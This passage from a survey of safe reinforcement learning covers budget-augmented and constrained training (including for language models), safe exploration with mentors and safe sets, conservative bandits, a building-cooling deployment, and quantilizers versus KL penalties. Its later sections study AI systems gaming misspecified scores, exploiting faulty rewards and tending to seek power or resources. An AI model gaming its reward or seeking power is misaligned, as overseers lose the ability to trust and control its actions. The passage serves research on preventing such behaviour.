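*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) modifies the agent's environment, without changing the training method, to make a cost limit hold in every run. The agent's state includes its remaining budget, which is the limit minus the cost so far. Once the budget drops below zero, a large fixed penalty replaces the reward at every later step.

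An agent that can see its remaining budget can take risks early and become careful when little is left. When Sootla and colleagues hid the budget in a task with a double pendulum, the agent played safe throughout, left part of the budget unused and performed much worse. An average can mislead even when the environment is deterministic after the start. In the same task, agents trained under average limits learned to ignore safety from some starting positions and make up for it from others.

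In theory, an infinite penalty guarantees that an optimal policy never exceeds the limit, if some policy can stay within it. In practice, the penalty has to be finite. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but at 10,000 and above, numerical problems caused some to return.

On a pendulum task, the Sauté agents stayed within the limit in every test run, while agents trained with CPO or learned multipliers exceeded it in some runs. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, a few Sauté runs still exceeded the limit, and in some others the agent gave up the task, which lowered the average reward. Each trained policy had 100 test runs, so by the 3/n rule, a policy with no violations could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%.

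PPOSauté's 25% score in the tests by Tomilin and colleagues is a more serious problem. On most of their tasks it behaved much like PPO with no limit, possibly because the penalty must suit the scale of each task's rewards. Sootla and colleagues had already met this difficulty in Safety Gym. Planning under limits that must hold at every step is also computationally hard. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites earlier work that proves this and offers approximations instead.

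### Language models and agents

The same methods now train language models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) adds multipliers to GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to one prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. The paper counts each violation as 1 and everything else as 0, so a limit of 0.01 allows at most 1% of answers to break the rule.

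GRPO also divides scores by their spread within the group. If the program first combines the reward and costs into one score, raising one multiplier changes that spread, which changes the effective weight of every other term. Girgis and colleagues instead scale the reward and each cost separately before combining them.

One study trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan routes for a simulated car, aiming for at least 99% compliance with each of three rules. On real road scenes, the share of plans that stayed on the drivable area rose from 78.9% to 92.8%, and the share without an at-fault collision rose from 95.3% to 95.7%. On synthetic scenes that test recovery from mistakes, the trained model's shares were 83.0% and 85.3%. It missed the 99% target for both rules, and by more on the unfamiliar synthetic scenes. The multipliers that penalize rule violations act only during training,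 so they can't correct the model if its situation changes afterwards.

A stricter reward, which cut the whole score to zero for any violation, did worse. Compliance with the drivable-area rule reached only 80.0%, and collisions became more common than before training. Under this reward, a plan that breaks one rule slightly scores the same as one that breaks them all, so the model gets no credit for partial improvement. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025), which aims to shorten models' written reasoning, also withholds all reward from any run that exceeds the length limit, but it trains with easier limits before the final one.

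In another test, Girgis and colleagues rewarded models for short answers to school maths problems and made correctness a constraint. The constrained 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% right using 257 tokens on average. A model trained with another method of balancing goals used 127 tokens but got 76.8% right.

Methods for agents sometimes limit the multiplier to keep training stable. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) trains agents for clinical decisions, where a serious error is failing to escalate a case that needs it. It caps the safety multiplier at 6 because a larger one would destabilize training. With a cap, the penalty is no longer guaranteed to rise until the agent complies. If λ were capped at 1.5 in the example with A and B, A would still be worth 4 at the cap and B only 2, so the agent would take A every time.

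### Writing or learning the cost function

All of these methods need someone to write a cost function. Ray and colleagues report the objection that constrained reinforcement learning merely moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. The Random Darknet Shopper's weekly budget was a badly chosen cost, since it allowed the bot to buy ecstasy. A cost can also discourage caution. *CAPO* (2026), a method for improving the prompts of language-model agents, penalizes both excess tool use and requests for a human agent. That makes sense for customer service, where staff time is expensive, but a shopping agent trained the same way might learn not to ask before a doubtful purchase.

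Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach a program the cost function in the same ways they teach it a reward. They also expect prohibitions to carry over between tasks better than goals do, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building. This is plausible, but Safety Gym did not test it, because its designers wrote all the costs by hand.

One way to learn a cost is from comparisons. People see two replies, *x* and *y*, and say which is more harmful. A program then fits a cost *c* to each reply so that

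P(*x* judged more harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*(*y*) − *c*(*x*)))

If 73% of people pick *x*, its cost should be about 1 higher than *y*'s. Adding 10 to every cost leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show which replies fall within a limit. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that Girgis and colleagues cite as a forerunner of theirs, therefore also uses people's labels of each reply as safe or unsafe to fix the zero point. It then trains the language model to be helpful while keeping the learned cost within a limit.

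Learned costs are likely to be least accurate for rare harms. If people judged 1,000 ordinary orders from the grocery agent at temperature 1, there would be a 75% chance that the agent never paid the wrong seller in any of them, in which case the program would learn nothing about that mistake. The designer can add examples, but only of harms that someone has thought of. Even with a correct cost function, standard methods learn to avoid unsafe events only by continuing to experience them, as Ray and colleagues point out.

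## Safe exploration

Safe exploration means keeping harm acceptable while an agent is learning, as well as afterwards. An agent can learn a safe policy without exploring safely. Suppose a grocery agent checks which of 200 unfamiliar sellers are honest by ordering once from each, and four fraudsters take $500 each. The agent never pays those four again, so its final policy is safe, but the household has lost $2,000. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that most guarantees for constrained agents hold only after training has converged, or only on average. Neither kind of guarantee is enough if a single violation can do lasting damage.

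A household can probably recover from losing $2,000, but some mistakes end an agent's learning altogether. In an example from *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), a robot averages about 89 points per trip on a direct route and 80 on a slower, safe one. The direct route eventually destroys the robot, so the safe route earns more in the long run.

An environment is ergodic if an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) note that researchers usually present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in practice. For example, a robot helicopter can't recover from a crash on its own.

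### Why exhaustive exploration ends badly

Without ergodicity, no learning rule can guarantee a good result. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

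One response is to ask only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this is dangerous. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

*V*\*(history) − *V*^π(history) → 0

in every environment that a computer program could simulate. *V*^π is the expected future reward under the agent's policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *V*\* is the most that any policy could earn from the same point. The standard is lenient, because an agent stuck in a trap where every action is equally bad meets it.

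Their argument runs as follows:

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. In the real environment, no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.
3. It follows that the agent tries everything. In any recognizable situation that keeps recurring, it carries out every computable plan of every finite length infinitely often.
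4. Destruction remains possible. Some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some short plan would destroy the agent with at least a fixed probability ε.
5. Therefore the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which the paper calls incapacitation.

The third step needs a proof. Suppose the agent stops trying some plan after 50 attempts. A second environment could be identical to the real one except that the 51st attempt brings maximal reward forever. Because the agent never makes that attempt, it has the same experience and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second environment, it keeps passing up maximal reward for something worse, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the starting assumption.

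A small fixed risk adds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 attempts.

### How strong the premises are

The easiest premise to reject is that an agent must be optimal in every computable environment. Those environments include ones where the laws of physics suddenly change, or where an action that has caused harm 50 times brings lasting benefit on the 51st. A designer who can rule out such environments has no reason to build an agent that keeps checking for them.

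Rejecting the premise does not make ordinary agents safe, because an agent that tries everything meets the fate described in the theorem even if it is not optimal. An epsilon-greedy grocery agent with ε fixed at 0.1 takes each of its four actions at least 2.5% of the time. At any point, the chance that its next three actions will be a particular sequence is therefore at least 1 in 64,000, and over an unlimited life it will carry out that sequence infinitely often. The same is true of softmax at a fixed temperature if the scores stay within some range.

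The No Heaven assumption is hard to object to because it rules out only uninterrupted maximal reward, so the agent can still receive maximal reward infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues also show that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even when the assumption fails.

The theorem assumes that the risk of destruction does not shrink towards zero, which is a strong assumption. If the surroundings became safer, so that the most dangerous plan had a 1 in 4 chance of destroying the agent on the first occasion, 1 in 9 on the next, then 1 in 16 and so on, the agent would have a 50% chance of surviving forever. Under the theorem, this would count as incapacitation. Cohen and colleagues defend the term by arguing that a capable agent in the real world could not lose all access to self-destruction without losing much of its other ability. That is plausible for destruction in general,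 but the theorem applies to any event, and the designer would want the agent to lose the ability to cause many events, such as paying the wrong seller.

The theorem also doesn't specify when the danger becomes serious. It concerns an infinite future, and a shopping agent that runs for three years may never get near that point.

### Asking for less, or knowing more

One reply is to stop requiring optimality and let the agent weigh the value of exploring against its risks. AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments, can do this and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give a simple example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% prior chance that the moment never comes and a 25% chance that it has already come. If rewards are discounted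 by 10% per step, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward has fallen to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring.

This behaviour is sensible, but it depends entirely on the agent's prior beliefs. An overconfident agent may explore recklessly, and a pessimistic one may never learn anything. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes the second problem as a self-confirming trap. An agent that always plans for a bad case keeps choosing a safe action that reveals nothing, so it never discovers that the alternative was better.

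Another approach is to give the agent knowledge in advance. The designer may know exactly which actions cause catastrophe, or may know one policy that is entirely safe. With either, the agent does not have to cause a catastrophe to learn about it. This works only if the knowledge is correct and complete.

### Letting a mentor take the risks

Cohen and colleagues describe an agent, Mentee, that explores by asking a mentor to choose its action. It is more likely to ask when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs.

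A proof shows that Mentee's probability of asking the mentor falls to zero, and that its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about the world and the mentor, so it can't keep learning substantial amounts forever. Once watching the mentor teaches it nothing more, it can predict how well the mentor's policy would do, and it will choose that policy unless it knows a better one. The proof requires that the true environment and the mentor's true policy be among those Mentee considers.

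These results show only that Mentee explores safely if its mentor is safe. When Mentee acts on its own, it may still generalize badly and walk into a trap. The paper's experiment used a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it asked for help on about 7% of steps. The mentor knew where every trap was, which most human supervisors would not.

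*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is also protected while it acts alone. The agent collects the most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 95%, then judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. For any event in a broad class, the designer can set the threshold high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if the designer doesn't know what the event is. But the protection ends once the mentor has caused the event, and the calculation is intractable for realistic sets of models.

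Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in the worst case an agent with a mentor must keep asking for help at a steady rate or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and that advice carries over between similar situations. Using advice from one situation in another at distance *d* adds at most *L* × *d* to the chance of catastrophe, for some constant *L*. The agent asks for help whenever nothing in its experience is close enough to the current situation.

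The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also seek reward. Over *T* steps, the number of requests grows no faster than roughly

*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2))

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving constants aside, an agent with a million steps would ask on about 3% of them if *n* is 1, and on about 53% if *n* is 10. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also relies on measuring perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which remains an unsolved problem.

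### Growing a safe set

Engineers who can't provide a mentor for every doubtful case can let the agent explore outwards from situations they know to be safe. Murali and colleagues use the example of a Mars rover that must stay off slopes steeper than 29 degrees, or a rise of 0.554 metres per horizontal metre.

1. Start with a few cells of the map that are known to be safe.
2. Measure the slope in the current cell and calculate a range that very probably contains the true value.
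3. Add a nearby cell if it would be safe even in the worst case. Suppose the slope here is at most 0.45 and can change by at most 0.08 from one cell to the next. The neighbouring cell is then at most 0.53, which is safe. A cell two steps away could be 0.61, so the rover can't yet enter it.
4. Keep only the cells that the rover can reach, and return from, without leaving the safe set.
5. Drive to the cell on the edge of the set where the uncertainty is greatest, measure again and repeat.

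With the paper's settings, the rover has at least a 95% chance of never entering an unsafe cell. The guarantee requires a safe starting point, a known limit on how fast the slope changes, well-behaved measurement noise, and complete knowledge of where each movement leads. On a 40-by-40 map of real Martian terrain, one sixth of it unsafe, the method explored without a violation in 0.79 seconds of computing time. An older method took 10.73 seconds and had one violation, but one violation on one map is weak evidence that the new method is safer.

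### Requiring a way back

The fourth step matters because a safe cell can still be a dead end. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to skiing into a valley with no lift. They call a plan safe if the agent, recalled at a random moment, would have at least a set probability of returning home.

To explore safely, an agent needs one return plan that works across most of the possibilities it considers likely. A list of safe places can't express this condition, because a safe plan and a fatal plan can use the same action in the same place and differ only in what the agent does next and how often. Knowing that a way back exists is also not enough. If the road home is equally likely to lead left or right, and the wrong turn is fatal, the agent can't rely on finding it.

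Deciding whether any such plan exists is NP-hard, so the computation becomes infeasible in practice for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Every plan that meets this condition is safe, provided that the agent's beliefs about its environment are sound, although the condition also excludes some safe plans.

### Staying near a baseline

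Many companies fear a long run of poor results more than a single disaster. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a firm that wants to test new versions of its web page but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. The constraint is that the following budget must never go below zero:

budget = expected earnings so far − (1 − α) × *t* × μ₀

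Here μ₀ is the average payoff of the usual page, *t* is the number of rounds so far, and α is the permitted loss, 0.1 in the example. If the usual page earns $0.50 per visitor, each visitor who sees it adds $0.05 to the budget. Showing a new page that might earn nothing could use up $0.45 of that budget, so the firm must show the usual page nine times before it can show the new one once.

In each round, Conservative UCB, the paper's method, picks the page with the highest plausible payoff, then calculates the budget as if every new page had its lowest plausible payoff. It shows the chosen page if the budget would stay at or above zero, and the usual page otherwise. As results come in, the ranges of plausible payoffs narrow and good pages use up less of the budget. The firm loses less this way than by building up the whole budget before it starts to explore.

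The guarantee assumes that the firm knows how well its usual page does. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) describes this assumption as reasonable for a strategy with a long record, and Wu and colleagues also give a version that learns the page's performance. The budget also accumulates, which is more troubling. After 10,000 visitors to the usual page, it reaches $500, enough to cover 1,111 consecutive visitors who bring in nothing. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) mentions a stricter rule that would apply to each round separately, but leaves it for future work.

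Actions in a bandit problem also have no lasting consequences, since the page shown to one visitor doesn't affect the next. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that in other environments, an exploratory action can lead to a situation where even the baseline policy does badly, so switching back to that policy doesn't restore its usual results.

### Cooling buildings

Designers can also let an agent make its first mistakes in a simulator, or train it on records of an existing system. Neither method harms anyone, but what the agent learns depends on the quality of the simulator or records. For example, records from a cautious controller contain little about actions it never took.

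A cooling project by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a maker of building systems, combined logged data with limited exploration in real buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that ran the chillers at a university and at a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and chose a 12-part action, made up of target values and on-off switches. It then worked as follows:

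1. Sample about 100,000 actions that respect fixed limits on each setting.
2. Predict each action's energy use and its effect on 24 further constraints, using several neural networks whose disagreement indicates how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Discard any action that might break a constraint once a margin for uncertainty is added. If water must stay below 10°C, a prediction of 9.2°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C passes with a margin of one standard deviation but fails with two.
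4. Usually take the remaining action with the lowest energy use, counting uncertainty against it. Occasionally draw one by softmax instead, with uncertainty counting in its favour.

The agent therefore explores at random, but only among actions it predicts to be acceptable. The building's own control system checks each action again and can change it. If no action looks safe, the agent returns control to the rule-based controller, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

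The agent retrained every day on all the data so far. One of the tests alternated daily between the agent and Trane's rule-based controller to allow for the weather. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. Luo and colleagues do not claim a strict guarantee, because the constraints hold only if the predictions are right. The operators tolerated small violations.

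The project grew out of earlier work on Google's data centres. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a similar five-minute cycle there, with readings from thousands of sensors. The economics survey does not count the data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control, but Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm resembles the one used there. The buildings were the harder test, because several chillers had to be coordinated and demand changed with the number of people inside.

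### Health trials with bounded probabilities

Mobile-health researchers use learning algorithms to decide when a phone should send a prompt. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure. In one arm, an algorithm sent reminders when a participant seemed likely to open the app within 30 minutes. Researchers have also deployed a learning algorithm in an oral-health trial (2024). Before MiWaves, a study on cannabis use among young adults, researchers tested the *reBandit* (2024) algorithm in a simulator built from earlier data.

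A learning algorithm that settles on one treatment too early can spoil a trial by leaving researchers with too little data on the alternative. *Power Constrained Bandits* (2020) solves this by keeping each treatment's probability between fixed bounds. In tests based on HeartSteps, a programme that encourages physical activity, this preserved the trial's ability to detect an effect while increasing activity.

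Suppose the probability of sending a reminder must stay between 20% and 80%. Even if the algorithm calculates a 99% chance that a reminder will help, it withholds the reminder 20% of the time. A researcher can later use importance sampling to estimate how a different policy would have performed, and no single decision gets a weight above 5. With a minimum probability of 0.1%, a weight could reach 1,000, and a few decisions could dominate the estimate.

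The bounds help keep the statistical analysis sound more than they protect the participants. A minimum probability makes the agent keep taking an action even after it learns that the action is worse. That is acceptable when the worst action is an unwanted reminder. But a grocery agent required to give each of its four actions at least a 1% chance would pay the wrong seller about 34 times as often as it would using softmax at temperature 1. The trials are safe mainly because the researchers allow only treatments that they would be willing to give anyone.

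### Whether the open web offers the same conditions

The cooling agent and the health algorithms choose from actions that people defined in advance. The physics of cooling is well understood, and engineers could list what must not happen. Both systems have a tolerable fallback: the cooling agent can hand control back to the old controller, and the health algorithms can send no message. Feedback arrives within minutes or hours, and most mistakes cause only discomfort or annoyance.

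An agent on the open web has far more possible actions, and the assumptions behind the guarantees fit it poorly.

| Assumption | Why it is doubtful on the open web |
|---|---|
| Danger changes gradually between similar situations | One different character in a web address can separate a shop from a fraud |
| The agent knows whether it can return | A refund depends on the seller or the bank |
| One round does not affect the next | A stolen card number puts every later order at risk |
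| Practice resembles the real task | Pages change, and fraudsters adapt to whatever works |
| The agent notices unfamiliar situations | Fraudsters design their pages to look familiar |

An agent shopping on the web has a good fallback, because it can usually decline to buy. It can also learn a lot before it commits to anything. A grocery agent can compare twenty sellers, read their terms and look for complaints without placing an order, although a hostile page may still mislead it. A designer can therefore allow wide exploration in reading and searching, but none in payments, messages or deletions. The agent needs to place a real order to learn some things, such as whether a new seller actually delivers. The user can decide whether that is worth the risk and how much money to put at stake.

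## Staying close to behaviour already trusted

Several methods of safe exploration start from behaviour that people already trust, such as a mentor's decisions or a firm's usual web page. An agent can also stay close to such behaviour after it has finished learning, in case its scores are wrong. The trusted behaviour then serves as a base policy, and the designer limits how far the agent may depart from it. The protection this gives depends on how the designer measures that distance.

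### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed an agent that uses randomness as its safeguard. Her design addresses a problem described in *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the idea. An agent that maximizes a score can do great harm if the score leaves out something people care about. For example, a program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

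A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base policy's actions:

1. Rank the actions by score.
2. Starting from the best, keep actions until their total probability under the base policy reaches q.
3. Draw one of them, in proportion to its probability under the base policy.

When q is 1, the agent imitates the base policy. As q nears zero, it acts more like a maximizer that chooses only among actions the base policy might take.

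Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base policy and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. In the definition that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses, every action above the cut-off has *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/q. The action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is never more than *D*(*a*)/q, and the actions below it get zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If the cost *c*(*a*) is never negative, a bound on the expected cost follows at once:

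Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*D*(*a*)/q) *c*(*a*) = (1/q) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the base policy's. The designer needs to know only the base policy's average cost, not which actions cause it.

Suppose a household's past orders had the same mix of outcomes as the grocery agent's at temperature 1, with an average loss of $0.78. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 then loses at most about $7.80 per order on average, however wrong its scores are. If the scores are right, it loses nothing, because the listed eggs make up 86.7% of the base policy and so fill the whole top tenth. If a fraudulent page raises the wrong seller's score to 6, that seller ranks first but fills only 0.029 of the 10 percentage points in the top tenth. The quantilizer therefore pays the fraudster in 0.29% of orders and loses $1.45 per order on average, while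 a greedy agent loses $500 every time. Even if the scores ranked all four actions backwards, the quantilizer would lose only $7.10 per order on average.

The bound on harm depends on the random draw. An agent that always took the best action in the top tenth would pay the fraudster every time, making that action 3,440 times as likely as under the base policy. If all of the base policy's hidden harm came from that action, the agent would multiply the harm by 3,440 too. Taylor proved that no policy that keeps every action to at most 1/q times its base probability has a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

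A designer can build a quantilizer without knowing the base policy's probabilities. The program draws 100 actions from the base policy, scores them and picks one of the best ten at random. On average, 100 × *D*(*a*) of the draws are action *a*, and each draw has at most a one in ten chance of being picked, so the program picks *a* with probability at most 10 × *D*(*a*). By the same reasoning, a program that draws ten actions and carries out the best one makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is under the base policy.

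### Five steps and a factor of 100,000

The cap applies to a single choice. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. This happens because the caps multiply across steps. If q is 0.1 at each of five steps, a sequence of actions can become 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as it is under the trusted behaviour.

Suppose a buyer loses $500 to a fraud only by making five bad choices: following an advertisement, leaving the usual shop, entering card details on a new site, dismissing the bank's warning and confirming the payment. A trusted buyer who makes the bad choice 10% of the time at each step falls for the fraud once in 100,000 orders on average. If the agent's scores always favour the bad choice, that choice fills the top tenth from which the agent picks at each step, so the agent falls for the fraud in every order.

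A quantilizer that ranks whole plans applies the factor of ten only once. It falls for the fraud at most once in 10,000 orders, so the average loss is at most five cents. The designer could also keep the choices separate and raise q to 0.63 at each step, since 1/0.63 to the fifth power is about 10. But then the agent can hardly improve on the base policy at any one step.

Choosing whole plans takes more computation because a plan must specify the agent's response to every situation it might meet. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that finds the best such plan in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the number of situations. But an agent on the open web faces too many situations to list, so it would have to sample plans and predict how each would turn out.

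### When the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the score may overlook harms but not large benefits. To see why it needs this assumption, suppose the score ignores some effects of a trusted investor's plans, and that these effects are a $1 million loss for half the plans and a $1 million gain for the other half. The hidden effects average zero, yet a quantilizer might pick only the losing plans. Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee under each assumption about hidden effects, provided that the hidden effects of the base policy are acceptable on average.

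| Hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, limited benefit | Quantilize |
| Limited harm, unlimited benefit | Imitate the base policy or maximize the score |
| Unlimited harm and benefit | Imitate the base policy |

*When to use quantilization*, an online essay on the same results, says the last row is the right model for a fully general autonomous agent, whose actions may have complex effects far into the future. The first row fits grocery shopping better, because no grocery purchase brings a huge benefit that the score misses.

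*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a related argument to faulty rewards. Its agent visits every state, then stays in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose 1% of states show falsely high rewards and 10% show rewards above a threshold of 0.9. A random pick from that 10% then has a genuine reward at least 90% of the time. An agent that always chose the state with the highest observed reward might get a false reward every time.

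Carey also tested quantilization in three simulated games, each with a score that differed from the real goal. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, although the goal was to reach the finish quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, although the goal was to move forward and stay upright. In Video Pinball, the agent saw the ordinary game score, but Carey deducted points from the real result if the ball spent time trapped between two bumpers. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to copy the best-scoring fraction of several hundred to several thousand human games.

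In all three games, an agent trained to maximize the score succeeded but performed badly on the real goal, where the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q at 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than imitation, although the paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperformed the baselines. Video Pinball was the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee. The weak result there is likely due in part to a shortage of data, since the best 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. The networks also only approximate the true quantilizer, so the proven bound does not strictly apply to them.

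### Where the trusted policy comes from

An obvious base policy is a model of what a person would do. If the model predicts people very well, it may put nearly all its probability on one action in each situation, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. If it predicts them badly, the spread of probability across actions reflects the model's uncertainty more than the range of things people do. One possible response is to vary details that should not matter, such as the order of the options, and collect the actions a person might take across these variations. This produces a real spread, but details that seem irrelevant sometimes matter.

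It is also hard to measure the average harm from the base policy without letting it act and do harm. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 harmless past orders show only that the base policy's rate of harm is below 0.3%, and a quantilizer with q at 0.1 could raise that limit to 3%. To show that the quantilizer's rate is below 0.3%, the designer would need about 10,000 harmless orders. A large shop probably has that many on record, but no such records exist for a task that no person has done before.

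### Whether the randomness adds anything

Critics have argued that a quantilizer is merely a maximizer with a very short output. In a long list of random draws from the base policy, about one in ten belongs to the best tenth, so a maximizer that can only choose one of the first ten or so does about as well as a quantilizer with q at 0.1. Naming the position of its choice takes a little over three bits. With q at one in a million, it takes about 20. These critics consider the quantilizer a failure because even a few bits from a very capable maximizer might be dangerous.

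The arithmetic is sound, but how dangerous those bits are depends on the list. Twenty bits may be enough to pick a program that starts an unrestrained maximizer from a list of arbitrary computer programs, but three bits applied to a list of grocery orders that a person might place can only pick one of those orders. The equivalence therefore shows how much a quantilizer's safety depends on its base policy, but it does not refute the bound.

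Another objection is that choosing at random does not by itself remove an agent's tendency to seek power, that is, to gain resources or keep its options open because this helps with almost any goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this tendency with the game Pac-Man. If the player turns left, a ghost kills him, and if he turns right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, cherry and apple, and in four of them the best outcome requires staying alive. Earlier work had proved such tendencies for agents that choose optimally. The paper extends them to many other decision rules, including softmax and quantilizing, both of which involve random choice.

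Their result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base policy, which gives every outcome the same probability. That is not a trusted policy, since it is as likely to pick any given catastrophic outcome as any given harmless one. MIRI hoped that a base policy drawn from human behaviour would make seizing resources extremely unlikely. If people do it in one plan out of a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it in at most one out of 100 million. The same tenfold limit applies to handing the task to a maximizer, which an agent that accepts any good enough result might do.

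Some designers of agents that aim for "good enough" results would prefer explicit safety criteria to plain randomization. They would measure, for example, how much power each plan gives the agent, and reject plans that give it too much. Such a test can catch a dangerous plan every time, while a quantilizer only makes the agent unlikely to choose one. But someone has to think of the criterion, and some natural measures, such as the number of situations an agent could reach, require too much computation to calculate exactly.

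A designer can also combine the two approaches by discarding the plans that fail the criteria and then quantilizing over the rest. If the discarded plans made up 20% of the base policy, the probabilities of the others rise by a factor of 1/0.8, so the cap relative to the original policy goes from 10 to 12.5. This small increase is worth accepting because discarding those plans removes the known dangers completely, and the cap still limits the dangers that nobody listed.

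### The KL penalty

Developers of language models use a softer form of closeness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's judgements to score replies, and training then pushes the language model towards high scores. The reward model is most reliable for text like the text it learned from, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀. Training maximizes

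E[*U*] − β × KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*))

*U* is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of how many times as likely each action has become, averaged over the new policy's own actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If everything the agent does has become ten times as likely, the divergence is 2.3 nats.

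The best policy under this penalty has a simple form, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses to explain why training can still reward the wrong outputs:

π(*a*) ∝ π₀(*a*) × exp(*U*(*a*)/β)

This is softmax at temperature β, weighted by the base policy. When the base policy gives two outputs equal probability, only the score determines which is more likely to be chosen, even if it overrates one of them. A large enough error in the score can therefore outweigh the base policy's preference for safe actions. The table gives the chance that the grocery agent pays the wrong seller when a fraudulent page raises that seller's score. The right eggs score 5, and the base policy is again the household's past orders.

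| Wrong seller's score | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | KL penalty, β = 1 | KL penalty, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.01% | Almost 0% |
| 6 | 0.29% | 0.09% | 88% |
| 20 | 0.29% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

A strong penalty does better than the quantilizer against a small error, but only the quantilizer's figure stays the same as the error grows.

A fixed limit on the divergence does not fully solve the problem, because the divergence is an average. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 never exceeds 2.3 nats. But an agent constrained only by that 2.3-nat limit could pay the wrong seller in 36% of orders, for an average loss of about $182. Nearly all of its divergence would come from that one action.

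*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) points out that in a random environment, the ratio between the best policy under a KL penalty and the base policy can be unbounded. The two policies' probabilities for a path are still related, more loosely, by a power law. If the power were one half, a path with a one in a million chance under the base policy could have a one in a thousand chance under the KL-penalized policy.

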